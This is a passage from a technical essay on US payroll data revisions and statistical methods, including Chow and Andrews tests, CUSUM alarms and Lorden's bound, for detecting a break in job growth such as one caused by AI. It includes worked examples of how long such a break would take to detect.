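In the noise column, the final estimate gives 64 percent of the weight to the second release, 23 percent to the first and 13 percent to the forecast, so an analyst who used only the second release would lose information. In the news column, the second release contains all the information in the first, so the first gets no weight.

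Correcting for noise can delay the detection of a break, because the forecast of 70,000 comes from past growth. If average growth has just fallen to minus 30,000, the first release is right, and the filter has replaced it with a small gain. The filter will keep pulling estimates towards the old average until the forecast reflects the new one.

### Payrolls are mostly news

Goto, Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *Employment Reconciliation and Nowcasting*, fitted a model of this kind to US employment from 1961 to 2019. They used the first three payroll releases and the first household figure for each month, and asked how best to combine the two surveys. The economist Justin Wolfers had suggested, as a rule of thumb, giving the payroll survey a weight of 80 percent and the household survey 20 percent.

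The model gives the household survey almost no weight. When only the first releases are available, the gain is 0.98 on the payroll figure and 0.03 on the household figure, so a household figure 100,000 higher than expected raises the estimate by only about 3,000 jobs. The second payroll release gets nearly all the weight when it arrives, as does the third a month later.

The household survey's errors are almost entirely noise, with a standard deviation of about 322,000, while the payroll errors are almost entirely news. The volatility of the payroll releases is consistent with this, since the standard deviation of the monthly change rises from 190,000 in the first release to 197,000 in the second and 202,000 in the third. For productivity, by contrast, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* that the best estimate of the trend combines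 several releases.

A sophisticated correction of the first payroll figure therefore improves accuracy little. Measured against the benchmarked data, the first release had an average absolute error of 82,500 jobs, compared with 82,600 for the model's real-time estimate. The model's error fell to 74,200 when later releases were included, so a test on the full sample alone would have shown a 10 percent improvement that was not available in real time.

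The result depends on revisions up to the third release. The model leaves out the benchmark revision, and its estimate of the truth is almost identical to the third release. Revisions in the first two months can be news even if the later benchmark revision is predictable. The benchmarked series is slightly less volatile than the third release, which hints at such predictability because pure news would not reduce volatility.

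The labels are also sensitive to extreme months. Payrolls fell by 20.8 million in April 2020. When Goto and colleagues added that year to their data, the estimated standard deviation of the news in the first payroll release dropped from 162,000 to 14,000, and the household survey appeared to contain a great deal of news. But the household survey still got almost no weight, because most of its apparent news duplicated what was in the payroll figures. The employment estimates from the models with and without 2020 had a correlation above 99 percent. Including 2020 therefore changes the description of the payroll survey's errors more than it changes the advice to follow that survey.

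### Revisions in weak labor markets

If first releases were regularly too high when the labor market was weak, a user could lower them before the revisions were published and detect a slowdown sooner. CFA Institute's *When Payrolls Matter Most, They May Mislead* (2026) reports such a pattern in benchmark revisions from 2003 to 2025. It defines a weak labor market as one where payroll growth has averaged less than 75,000 a month over six months. The average monthly revision was minus 18,000 in weak periods and plus 7,000 in other periods. The difference was statistically significant, and a similar pattern appeared in data going back to 1955.

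The evidence is weaker than it looks because twelve months share each correction, so 23 years of data contain roughly 23 independent corrections, not 276. CFA Institute acknowledges this but replies that the yearly corrections show the same general pattern. However, the weak years since 2003 fall mostly in the Great Recession and its aftermath, the pandemic and 2025. The correction for March 2009 alone was minus 902,000. If about 60 months counted as weak, that one correction would contribute minus 15,000 to the average of minus 18,000.

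Hindsight can also make downward revisions seem typical of weak months. When revisions are news, bad late information lowers a month's final figure, so anyone who sorts months by their final figures will find downward revisions among the weak ones, even though nobody could have predicted them. Recession dates have the same flaw because economists set them afterwards. In the 18 months of the Great Recession, Goto and colleagues found an average monthly job loss of 286,000 in the first releases, 340,000 in the third and 410,000 after benchmarking. These averages show that early figures understated the collapse, but not that a user in early 2008 had grounds for lowering them. A fair test has to classify each month using only the vintage available at the time.

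Quinlan and Pinheiro (2025), in *BLS Payroll Revisions*, examined whether revisions could warn of recessions. They found some evidence that revisions around turning points follow the direction of the economy and that successive revisions tend to be similar. But large revisions often occurred without a recession following, and out-of-sample forecasts performed poorly. Even within the sample, other indicators, such as new claims for unemployment benefits, performed better.

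Weak labor markets do not always bring downward revisions either. The Philadelphia Fed's *Revisions to Nonfarm Payroll Employment* (2011) found upward revisions to the first releases in the months just after the recession ended in June 2009, when the labor market was still very weak. Revisions may depend more on whether conditions are improving or worsening than on how good they are. But the benchmark correction for March 2010 was large, so a model should treat the early revisions and the benchmark separately.

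The latest benchmark is another counterexample so far. BLS originally estimated average growth of only 18,000 jobs a month for the year to March 2026, well inside CFA Institute's weak range. Yet in June, Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) reported that early indicators pointed to an upward revision. The preliminary revision was instead slightly negative. American Action Forum calculates that it lowers growth by 7,000 jobs a month to 11,000, a much smaller reduction than the historical average for weak periods.

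The evidence that benchmark revisions are related to earlier ones is better. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* tested, for each year from 2010 to 2025, whether earlier revisions helped explain newly benchmarked figures after accounting for unemployment and previously published payrolls. When the test included revisions to all the earlier months studied, going back 26 months, the result was significant at the 1 percent level in every year. However, the relationship has weakened recently, and a significant result does not show that a forecast made beforehand would have been accurate. *Forecasting Revisions to U.S. Jobs Report Data* (Dorfman, Li and Zhang, 2025) argues that a Bayesian model can forecast revisions to the jobs report.

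On this evidence, it is safer to keep the central estimate unchanged and widen the uncertainty around it than to subtract a fixed amount from every weak first release. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* reports that from 1980 to 2025, the total revision to a monthly change averaged plus 7,000 jobs, but half of all revisions fell outside the range from minus 58,000 to plus 67,000. When growth is slowing, the uncertainty range should extend somewhat further on the downside. A slowdown confined to new firms might produce different revisions from a recession.

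### Fitting a method to the data it will receive

To capture normal behavior, analysts usually fit a forecasting model or an alarm to the latest vintage of past data, in which almost every month has been revised several times. But they then run it on first releases, which have not yet been revised.

Because first releases are noisy, this mismatch makes a model overreact to weak reports. Suppose next month's job growth normally departs from its average by 0.6 times as much as this month's true growth does. A model fitted to mature data will estimate a coefficient of 0.6. If the true departures have a standard deviation of 200,000 and the first release adds noise with a standard deviation of 100,000, only 80 percent of the variance in first releases is real. The right coefficient for a first release is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. For a first release 100,000 below average, the model fitted to mature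 data would forecast a shortfall of 60,000 instead of 48,000.

With pure news the coefficient stays at 0.6, so the damage should be small for payrolls. But the two series can also have different averages. From 1961 to early 2019, the average monthly gain was 119,000 in the first release and 138,000 in the benchmarked series. An alarm calibrated on the benchmarked series and then run on first releases would show job growth 19,000 a month below normal when nothing had changed, a gap more than a third the size of a 50,000 break.

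The remedy is to fit the model to data that had been revised as little as the data it will receive in use. For each past date, the analyst uses the vintage available that day, in which the newest figure is a first release, the one before it a second release, and so on. In work that Ahmed cites, Evan Koenig, Sheila Dolmas and Jeremy Piger showed that the vintage used to fit a model can affect how well it forecasts. The analyst still has to decide what the model should predict, because the best forecast of the next first release may differ from the best forecast of the benchmarked figure.

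Old first releases are a good guide only if BLS still produces first releases in the same way. BLS changed its birth-death forecast in January 2026, so there is less than a year of data from the current method. Both levels used to calculate a growth rate must also come from the same vintage. The February 2026 benchmark lowered the level of employment by hundreds of thousands of jobs, so subtracting December's level in the old vintage from January's level in the new one would have shown a large job loss that never happened.

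Agyekum and Obese tested how much using real-time rather than revised data affects inflation forecasts. They compared eight models, ranging from a rule that inflation will stay the same to machine-learning methods, using US data from 2000 to 2026. They refitted each model every month and forecast inflation three, six and twelve months ahead. Models given real-time data were about as accurate as models given revised data, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant.

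But the models could reach similar accuracy in very different ways. With revised data, one model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), relied most on inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. With real-time data, that predictor fell to sixth of nine, and the consumer price index became far more important. A researcher using revised data could therefore have recommended watching an indicator that was of little use at the time.

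The size of that shift is doubtful. Agyekum and Obese report revisions to yearly PCE inflation with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, which is implausibly large for a rate that is usually between 1 and 3 percent. The most likely explanation is that some of their growth rates combine price levels from before and after a change of base year. The small difference in accuracy also may not hold for payrolls. BLS hardly revises the consumer price index, which they both forecast and used as a main predictor, but it heavily revises the payroll series that an alarm for a break in job growth depends on.

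Ahmed proposes giving a forecasting model the history of releases instead of only the latest figures. The proposed model, VINTAGE-TS, builds on Chronos-2, an existing model trained on many kinds of time series. It adds as inputs each figure's first archived value, the total revision since then, the number of changes and the time since publication. It jointly forecasts the next first release and the value for the same month as it stands 180 days later. The joint forecast gives a range for the revision, which an alarm could use to estimate whether a weak figure was likely to last.

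Ahmed has tested the design only on artificial data, so there is no evidence yet that it improves employment forecasts. For US payrolls, the later target, set at 180 days, would always miss the benchmark that brings in the tax-record count, which arrives about 10 to 21 months after a month's first release. Ahmed also points out that when a pretrained model is tested on past data, its training data may already include the revised figures. Rebuilding the old vintages cannot remove them from the training data, and only forecasts recorded before publication would rule the problem out.

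## Statistical alarms for a change in a series

After choosing the right vintage, an analyst still needs a rule for deciding whether the figures contain a break. Look-back tests examine a finished sample once, but an early warning requires a running alarm, which reaches a new decision whenever a figure arrives. Economists have put more work into look-back tests, as Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani point out in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024). Rerunning a look-back test every month does not make it a working alarm.

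### Looking back over a finished sample

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 looks for a break at a date that the analyst fixes in advance. To apply it to job growth, the analyst measures how far each month lies from a single average for the whole sample, squares the distances and adds them up to get *S*. Separate averages before and after the chosen date give two smaller sums, *S*₀ and *S*₁. If there was a break, two averages fit much better than one. For a sample of *T* months, van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, gives the statistic as

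*W* = *T* × (*S* − *S*₀ − *S*₁) / (*S*₀ + *S*₁)

Suppose monthly job growth has a standard deviation of 60,000 around its average, and that average is 30,000 lower in the second half of a ten-year sample. *W* is then about 7.5. If the average had not changed, *W* would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the test detects a break.

The hard part is choosing the date to test. For AI, an obvious choice is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but hiring was also slowing then after the post-pandemic boom. Boldea and Hall warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date.

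Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, dealt with this by calculating the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the highest value. The highest of many values is usually large even when nothing has changed, so the test needs a higher limit. For a change in one average, the 5 percent limit rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. If the highest *W* is 7.5, Chow's test at that date indicates a break and Andrews's test does not. An analyst who runs a Chow test at the most suggestive date on a chart has made the same search without applying the higher limit.

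Most users exclude the first and last 15 percent of the sample from the search. Near either end, one of the two averages is based on only a few months, so a single odd month can produce a huge *W*. The theory behind the critical values also requires excluding a fixed fraction of the sample at each end.

This exclusion severely limits early detection. With ten years of monthly data ending in November 2026, the latest break the test can detect began in June 2025. A longer sample makes the delay worse, because the excluded 15 percent covers more time. With thirty years of data, the latest possible date is June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

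A sample can contain several breaks. The usual procedure, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron introduced in 1998, tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on, commonly up to five. Boldea and Hall recommend testing at the 1 percent significance level at each step, which keeps the chance of a false finding across the whole sequence to at most about 5 percent.

They also recommend simulating the critical values, because the published ones assume that volatility stays constant when there is no break. The analyst fits a single average, multiplies each month's residual (its distance from that average) by a random number such as plus or minus one, adds the average back and recalculates the highest *W*. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows what values to expect without a break. Each residual stays in its own month, so a volatile year remains volatile in every simulated series.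 An analyst would still probably have to exclude April 2020 or model it separately, because it would dominate the rest of the sample.

### Testing the last few months

The test in Andrews (2003), *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, avoids the 15 percent rule and can use as few as one observation after the suspected break. Chow had also proposed a test for this situation, but even in long samples it is valid only under narrow conditions, including independent and normally distributed errors.

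The idea is to compare the latest months with every earlier stretch of the same length. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the last six months of a ten-year sample are unusual. For a model with a constant average, the statistic is

ψ = 6 × (average residual over the six months)² / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the residuals over the full sample. The analyst then calculates the same statistic for all 109 overlapping six-month stretches in the preceding 114 months. If fewer than 5 percent of them have a larger value, the test rejects stability. Because the comparison uses real stretches of the series, it allows for months that resemble their neighbors. The working-paper version, *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2002), requires only that the series be stationary and ergodic when there is no break, meaning roughly that its behavior stays the same over time and that a long enough sample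 reveals it.

A rise in volatility can look like a break, and a fall in volatility can hide a real one. In the example, with a standard deviation of 60,000 and independent months, the six-month average has to be about 48,000 away from normal for a rejection. If the standard deviation doubles and average growth stays the same, chance alone will push the average past that limit about a third of the time instead of 5 percent. This is a practical problem for payrolls, whose early revisions have been larger since 2020.

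Van Norden handled a known fall in volatility by rescaling the data to a common volatility before testing. Rescaling is harder when the volatility may have changed only a few months ago, because the analyst must then estimate both the new volatility and the new average from the same few months of data. The test also requires knowing when the suspected break began. Trying six months, then nine, then twelve is again a search over dates, which needs its own critical values.

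### Why an ordinary test cannot run every month

A test at the 5 percent level has a one in 20 chance of finding a break when there is none. That is tolerable for a single test, but an analyst who ran an independent test every month would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year and a 71 percent chance within two.

Monthly tests overlap because each reuses most of the data from the one before, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if the tests were independent. Suppose the analyst knows the old average and tests each month whether the average since monitoring began differs from it. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14 percent after five months, 19 percent after ten and 25 percent after twenty.

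Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) showed in *Monitoring Structural Change* that the probability of finding a nonexistent break rises towards one as a look-back test is repeated indefinitely. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running sum of pure noise, measured in its own standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

One of the two main ways to deal with this is to accept that there will be false alarms and control how often they happen. The other is to raise the limit as monitoring goes on, so that the chance of ever having a false alarm stays at 5 percent.

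### The CUSUM alarm, step by step

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is the standard alarm among those that tolerate occasional false alarms. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory quality control. Before that, factories used a chart devised by Walter Shewhart, which signals whenever a single measurement falls outside set limits. An alarm that sounds whenever one month's job change is negative is a Shewhart chart. It is slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier months, as Halme and Koivunen explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

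CUSUM accumulates evidence. Let *f*₀ be the distribution of monthly job growth before the break and *f*₁ the distribution after it. Each new figure *x* adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two, and the total never falls below zero:

*W*ₙ = max{0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log[*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)]}

Suppose job growth has averaged 70,000 a month, the analyst is looking for a drop to 10,000, and the standard deviation is 60,000 in both cases. If growth is normally distributed, the logarithm is (40,000 − *x*) / 60,000, where *x* is the month's growth and 40,000 is the midpoint between the two averages. Multiplying by 60,000 puts the total in jobs. Each month below the midpoint adds its shortfall to the total, and each month above it subtracts the excess.

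In this made-up series, average growth drops in month 4 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 180,000. All figures are in thousands.

| Month | Change in jobs | 40 minus the change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +95 | −55 | 0 |
| 2 | +30 | +10 | 10 |
| 3 | +80 | −40 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | +50 | 50 |
| 5 | +35 | +5 | 55 |
| 6 | −40 | +80 | 135 |
| 7 | +25 | +15 | 150 |
| 8 | −30 | +70 | 220 (alarm) |

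The alarm sounds in the fifth month of the new regime, although jobs grew in two of those five months. Without the floor at zero, years of good growth would push the total far below zero, and a slowdown would take longer to trigger the alarm. The month after the total was last at zero gives a rough date for the break.

### Run length, delay and Lorden's bound

The threshold of 180,000 determines both how often false alarms occur and how long the alarm takes to detect a break. The *average run length* is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time from the break to the alarm. The table gives both for the example, using a standard approximation that assumes monthly values are independent and normally distributed. The delay counts the month of the break as the first month and assumes the running total is zero when the break occurs, which is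 the worst case.

| Threshold (jobs) | Average run length | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 39 months | 4.4 months |
| 180,000 | 119 months | 6.4 months |
| 240,000 | 338 months | 8.3 months |
| 300,000 | 938 months | 10.3 months |

Each step down the table makes false alarms about three times rarer and costs about two more months of delay. The pattern is general. In 1971 Gary Lorden, whose early work on the problem grew out of collaborations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, proved that no alarm can escape it. When the average run length γ is long, the worst-case average delay of any rule grows at least like

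log γ / *I*

where *I* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two distributions. In plain words, *I* is the average amount of evidence that one month from the new regime provides for the new distribution over the old one. Dividing the evidence required by the evidence per month gives the number of months.

For a drop of size δ in a normally distributed series, *I* equals δ² / (2σ²). In the example, *I* is 0.5, so multiplying the run length by about 2.7 adds two months to the delay. Halving the size of the break or doubling the noise makes the delay roughly four times as long. An analyst can therefore make false alarms much rarer by accepting a moderately longer delay, but detecting a small break quickly would mean accepting many more false alarms.

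The bound describes how the delay grows with the run length, but it is not an exact minimum at every setting. For a run length of 119 months, the formula gives a delay of 9.6 months, while the actual average is 6.4. The gap stays at a little over three months for the longer run lengths in the table, so it becomes a smaller share of the delay. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's worst-case measure if the months are independent and the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change.

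Detection times vary widely around their average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which CUSUM detects a shift of one-tenth of a standard deviation after 60 observations. In *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), another rule took about 500 observations to detect a simulated shift of the same size. The two rules had different thresholds, so chance explains only part of the difference. In monthly data, 60 observations span five years and 500 span more than forty.

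### A boundary that limits false alarms for good

Chu and colleagues chose to limit the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring continues. The analyst begins with *m* months of history known to contain no break. From then on, each new month's departure from the average of all earlier months goes into a running sum *Q*, which can move in either direction. After *k* months of monitoring, the alarm sounds if

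|*Q*ₖ| ≥ σ√*m* × √{(1 + *k*/*m*) × [*a*² + ln(1 + *k*/*m*)]}

This is the form of the boundary in Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, applied to a sum that starts at zero when monitoring begins. The constant *a* sets the false-alarm rate, which is 5 percent when *a*² is about 6. The boundary rises just fast enough that noise will probably never reach it.

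This protection slows detection. With five years of history and a standard deviation of 60,000, the sum must reach 1.27 million jobs to trigger an alarm after a year of monitoring, an average shortfall of about 105,000 a month. After two years, the average shortfall needed is 58,000 a month. If the drop of 60,000 from the CUSUM example began when monitoring did, the sum would cross the boundary after about two and a half years, ignoring random variation. CUSUM took about six months, but that example assumed the old average was known and accepted a false alarm about every ten years.

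No single boundary is best for every break. Ghezzi and colleagues study boundaries that start low, which detect early breaks quickly but do worse on late ones. They propose running several boundaries at once and raising an alarm when the sum crosses any of them, with critical values that account for the extra chances of a false alarm.

### A probability instead of a threshold

Policymakers may find it more useful to know how probable a break is. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev showed how to calculate this, and proved that sounding an alarm when the probability passes a fixed level is optimal if a break is equally likely to begin in any month that has not yet seen one. Let ρ be that monthly chance. Each new figure updates the odds that a break has happened:

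new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)

With ρ at 1 percent and the eight months in the CUSUM table, the probability of a break is 1 percent in month 3, 24 percent in month 6 and 58 percent in month 8, when the CUSUM alarm sounds. With ρ at 0.1 percent, the probability in month 8 is only 12 percent. This dependence is awkward for AI because economists disagree widely about how likely a break is, and there are few historical examples to settle it. But ρ is an explicit input, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can apply the same likelihood ratios to their own starting odds.

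Regime-switching models, a related approach, assume that the series moves back and forth between states, such as high growth and low growth, and estimate the probability of each. They suit recessions better than a lasting break because they assume that the economy can return to its old state. They also work poorly when a new state looks like neither of the old ones.

### Where labor data depart from the textbook

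The basic theory assumes that the analyst knows the old average, that monthly values are independent, that the change is sudden, and that there is one series to watch. Labor data violate all four assumptions, with effects large enough to change the choice of threshold.

An error in the estimate of the old average changes the false-alarm rate. An average estimated from 25 months with a standard deviation of 60,000 has a standard error of 12,000. If the estimate is one standard error too high, at 70,000 when the true average is 58,000, the CUSUM alarm's average run length before a false alarm falls from 119 months to about 48. A longer history gives a more precise average, but it may include a period when growth was different.

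*Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (Ross, 2013) describes a method that does not fix the old average. Every month, the method splits the series at each possible date, compares the means and variances of the two parts, and keeps the largest difference. Simulations set the thresholds so that false alarms come at the chosen rate despite the repeated testing. Ross found that an earlier version was too slow to detect changes because splits with fewer than five observations on one side gave inflated values, which raised the thresholds. The corrected method starts after 20 observations.

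*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses two sets of confidence intervals, one calculated forwards from the start of the data and one backwards from the newest figure, and raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. This works for many kinds of data, but like any method it needs enough months before the break to establish what was normal, and one month is not enough.

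Even the best possible method is slower to detect a change when the old distribution is unknown. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved a version of Lorden's bound for this case, where *I* measures the distance from the new distribution to the closest possible old one. If the old average could have been anything between 50,000 and 70,000, a new average of 10,000 counts as a drop of 40,000, even if the old average was really 70,000. The delay then grows 2.25 times as fast as it would for a known drop of 60,000.

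Correlation between months makes ordinary weak spells look like breaks. If each month's departure from average has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, halving with each further month, the standard deviation of a running sum over many months is about 73 percent larger than it would be with independent months. Ghezzi and colleagues allow for this by scaling their boundary with the *long-run variance*, which includes the correlations. Another solution is to model the correlation and monitor the model's prediction errors. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2002) improved the control of false alarms for such models in short samples. But after a break, the model's predictions partly adjust to the new level. With a correlation of 0.5, a permanent drop of 60,000 produces a prediction error of 60,000 in the first month and only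 30,000 in each later month.

Gradual change delays the alarm because the early months provide little or no evidence. If growth slides from 70,000 to 10,000 in steps of 5,000, the average takes six months to reach the midpoint, and the CUSUM total tends to rise only after that. Xie and colleagues review methods for series that pass through several phases after a change, but these methods need some idea of what the phases look like. Economists can also let the average drift continuously and estimate its path, as Luca Benati did for productivity in several economies. According to van Norden, the 90 percent interval for US trend growth at the end of the sample was 1.6 percentage points wide, so the estimates could not establish that the trend had changed.

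Watching many series multiplies the false alarms. If an analyst runs the CUSUM alarm on 20 independent occupations, each with an average run length of 119 months, a false alarm will sound about every six months. To get back to one every ten years, each occupation needs an average run length of nearly 200 years. By Lorden's logic, this adds log(20) / 0.5, or about six months, to the detection delay, roughly doubling it. Halme and Koivunen review methods that instead limit the share of alarms that are false, which makes sense if the aim is to list affected occupations for further study.

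If several series break at about the same time, an analyst can find the change sooner by monitoring them together. Groen and colleagues adjust the series for their correlations, calculate a running sum for each and sound the alarm when the largest sum crosses a boundary. In their simulations, this usually worked better than watching a single series if enough of them broke together. Applied to about 80 components of the UK retail prices index, the method indicated a possible break in 2005 that monitoring the overall index would have missed. They describe the evidence as less than overwhelming, and they found no sign of a break in the version of the index that excludes mortgage interest, which was the official inflation target for much of the period.

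This approach suits an AI-driven break that, for example, slows hiring in software, customer support and clerical work at once but hardly moves the national total. Averaging the running sums may work better than taking the largest when most series change. Using many series can also help date a break. Boldea and Hall note that, as data accumulate, panel methods can identify the actual date, while single-series methods can generally identify only its approximate position in the sample. The joint alarm does not identify the kind of change, however, and a recession would also set it off.

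### What a revision does to a running alarm

An analyst can update a CUSUM using only its last total and the newest figure, as long as published figures never change. Payroll figures are revised, so the analyst has to recompute the whole series of totals whenever a new vintage arrives.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the statistical agency reports a gain of 30,000 for month 9. In the same release, it raises its figure for month 7 from 25,000 to 45,000 and its figure for month 8 from a loss of 30,000 to a gain of 15,000. Both revisions are of an ordinary size for payrolls.

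| Month | Total if past inputs stay fixed | Total recomputed on the new vintage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| 7 | 150,000 | 130,000 |
| 8 | 220,000 (alarm) | 155,000 |
| 9 | 230,000 (alarm) | 165,000 |

The alarm does not sound when the test is run on the new vintage, so the analyst has to withdraw it. The withdrawal is a mistake in this example, because growth did drop in month 4. Revisions can also create an alarm for a month that looked fine at the time. A fair record of the method's performance therefore has to include the date each alarm first sounded, the data vintage that triggered it, and any withdrawal.

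The yearly benchmark revision is a much bigger disturbance. If the old average stayed fixed, the correction for March 2025 could increase a CUSUM total by as much as 898,000, five times the threshold in the example. The resulting alarm might be right about the slowdown, but the correction came eleven months after the period it covered.

Look-back tests have the same problem. When van Norden repeated the end-of-sample test on successive vintages of Canadian productivity data, revisions sometimes removed evidence of a break and sometimes created it. Probabilities from regime-switching models are no more stable. Van Norden cites James Kahn and Robert Rich's model of US productivity, which at first gave a probability well below 10 percent that growth was in its low state in early 2006. By December 2008 the estimate for the same quarter was above 95 percent, and fifteen months later it was below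 60 percent. Such updates use data from later quarters as well as revised data, so revisions may not explain all of the movement.

Recomputing also invalidates the average run lengths in the earlier table, which assume that each month can contribute to a false alarm only once. Each revision gives it another chance, and Agyekum and Obese count about 13 revisions to the average payroll figure. The analyst can estimate the true false-alarm rate by running the complete procedure, including any withdrawals, on stored vintages. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses vintages this way to evaluate recession detection. Such a test measures the harm that revisions do, but the alarm still treats the newest figure as equally reliable as an old one.

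No published alarm appears to both model the revisions to job counts and control false alarms across vintages. The closest match comes from epidemiology, where recent case counts are too low until late reports arrive. *Bayesian outbreak detection in the presence of reporting delays* (2015) accounts for the missing reports, so its alarm can signal an outbreak before recent counts are complete. Late case reports mostly raise the counts, but payroll revisions go both ways and come from new seasonal factors and the benchmark as well as late reports. Ahmed models revisions explicitly, but for forecasting.

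A partial remedy is to give new figures less weight. If a first release contains noise with a standard deviation of 45,000 on top of the usual 60,000, its contribution to the CUSUM total should be 64 percent as large, and the analyst can restore the full weight once the noise is gone. But this works only for noise, and early payroll revisions are mostly news. Giving the last two or three months less weight also wouldn't help with a benchmark revision that changes twelve months at once.

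## How long a break in payrolls would take to show

If monthly job growth fell permanently by 50,000, a CUSUM alarm on the payroll survey would take about 11 months to detect it. This illustrative estimate assumes that growth drops overnight from one known average to another, that monthly figures differ from the average only by independent random noise, and that the analyst accepts one false alarm every 120 months.

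Job growth averaged 48,000 a month over the twelve months before October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a fall of 50,000 a month would end that growth.

### The calculation

Let *D* be the fall in monthly job growth, *S* the standard deviation of the noise, and *d* = *D*/*S*. The analyst first finds the threshold that gives one false alarm in 120 months, then works out how long the running total takes to reach it after a break. The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation that covers both steps, and Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, tested it by simulation. For this alarm it reduces to two equations:

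(eˣ − *x* − 1) / (*d*²/2) = 120

delay = (e⁻ˣ + *x* − 1) / (*d*²/2)

Here *x* is the threshold, in units of log-likelihood, plus 1.166*d*. The extra term is there because the running total usually overshoots the threshold.

For a fall of 50,000 and noise of 75,000, *d* is 0.667 and *d*²/2 is 0.222. The first equation becomes eˣ − *x* − 1 = 26.7, which gives *x* = 3.44. The second then gives (0.03 + 2.44) / 0.222, or 11.1 months. The alarm sounds when the running total passes about 300,000 jobs.

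The same steps give the other delays in this table.

| Fall in monthly job growth | Delay if *S* = 75,000 | Delay if *S* = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 months | 30 months |
| 50,000 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 5.5 months |

Small breaks take much longer to detect than large ones, but employment's shortfall by then varies less than the delay. With noise of 75,000, employment would be about 420,000 below its old path when the alarm detected the largest of these breaks, and about 630,000 below it for the smallest.

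For a shift of one standard deviation and a false alarm every 200 observations, the approximation gives an average delay of 7.34 observations, close to the 7.31 that Chen and colleagues found in simulations. But individual delays in those simulations had a standard deviation of 4.2, more than half the average. If delays vary in the same proportion here, an alarm that takes 11 months on average could easily take 5 or 17.

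### How much noise there is

The 75,000 used for *S* is close to the payroll survey's current standard error of about 74,000. First estimates are somewhat noisier. *Ensuring the Quality of U.S. Statistics*, a BLS presentation (Maxfield 2025), gives standard errors of 81,687 for first estimates and 72,680 for second estimates. With the standard error for first estimates, the delay in detecting a 50,000 fall is 12.4 months. An alarm that ignored first estimates and waited a month for the second would take 10.7 months plus the extra month, or 11.7 in total. Ignoring the newest figure therefore does not slow detection in this example, although an alarm that gave each release its proper weight should do at least as well as either.

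Strikes, storms and uneven hiring add to the noise from sampling error, because they make true job growth vary from month to month even when its average stays the same. If these real swings are independent of the sampling error, the two variances add. Real swings of 50,000 and sampling error of 75,000 give an *S* of about 90,000, as in the right-hand column of the table.

The monthly changes that Brown charts for January to November 2026 have a standard deviation of roughly 110,000. At that level of noise, a 50,000 fall takes about 18 months to detect. Eleven months of data are too few to measure volatility well, though, and February's loss and March's rebound account for more than half of the variance. Even before allowing for revisions, a detection time of 11 months seems to be the optimistic end of the range for a 50,000 fall.

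### If the first release shows half of the fall

Suppose payroll growth falls by 50,000 but the published figures show a fall of only 25,000, because the seasonal adjustment and the birth-death forecast still reflect the old pattern. The noise is unchanged, so halving the visible fall raises the detection delay from 11 to 25 months if the analyst has set the alarm to look for a fall of 25,000. If the analyst expected a fall of 50,000 and set the alarm for that, the delay would be about 27 months.

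How much this matters depends on when BLS publishes the missing half. If it arrives with the third estimate, only the two latest months are too high at any time. An analyst who recomputes the running total with each new vintage would then lose about two months, making the total delay about 13 months. The 25-month figure applies when the third estimate is as wrong as the first.

Even then, the yearly benchmark may arrive before the alarm is triggered. For a break in April 2026, BLS would incorporate the missing jobs in February 2028, 22 months later. It would publish a preliminary figure in summer 2027, but an analyst might not recognise it as evidence of a break, because 25,000 missing jobs a month add up to 300,000 over a year, about the size of an average benchmark revision.

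First releases understated the slowdown in 2025. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table of estimates, the first releases showed average gains of 216,000 jobs a month in 2024 and 135,000 from January to August 2025, a fall of 81,000. The third estimates, published two months after the first, fell by 128,000, from 196,000 to 68,000. The first releases showed about 63 percent of that slowdown. If they showed the same share of a 50,000 fall in monthly job growth, and later estimates did not add the rest, the delay would be between 19 and 20 months.

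These months are a poor basis for a general rule because they stand out for how large their revisions were. But there are earlier cases, such as September 2008, for which BLS first reported a loss of 159,000 jobs and, in its third estimate, a loss of 403,000. The slowdown then was so severe that even the first figures were alarming. In a smaller break, an error of that size could make the first figures look normal.

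### If the first release is too high every month

Spread evenly over a year, the March 2025 benchmark correction of 898,000 jobs amounts to an overstatement of about 75,000 a month.

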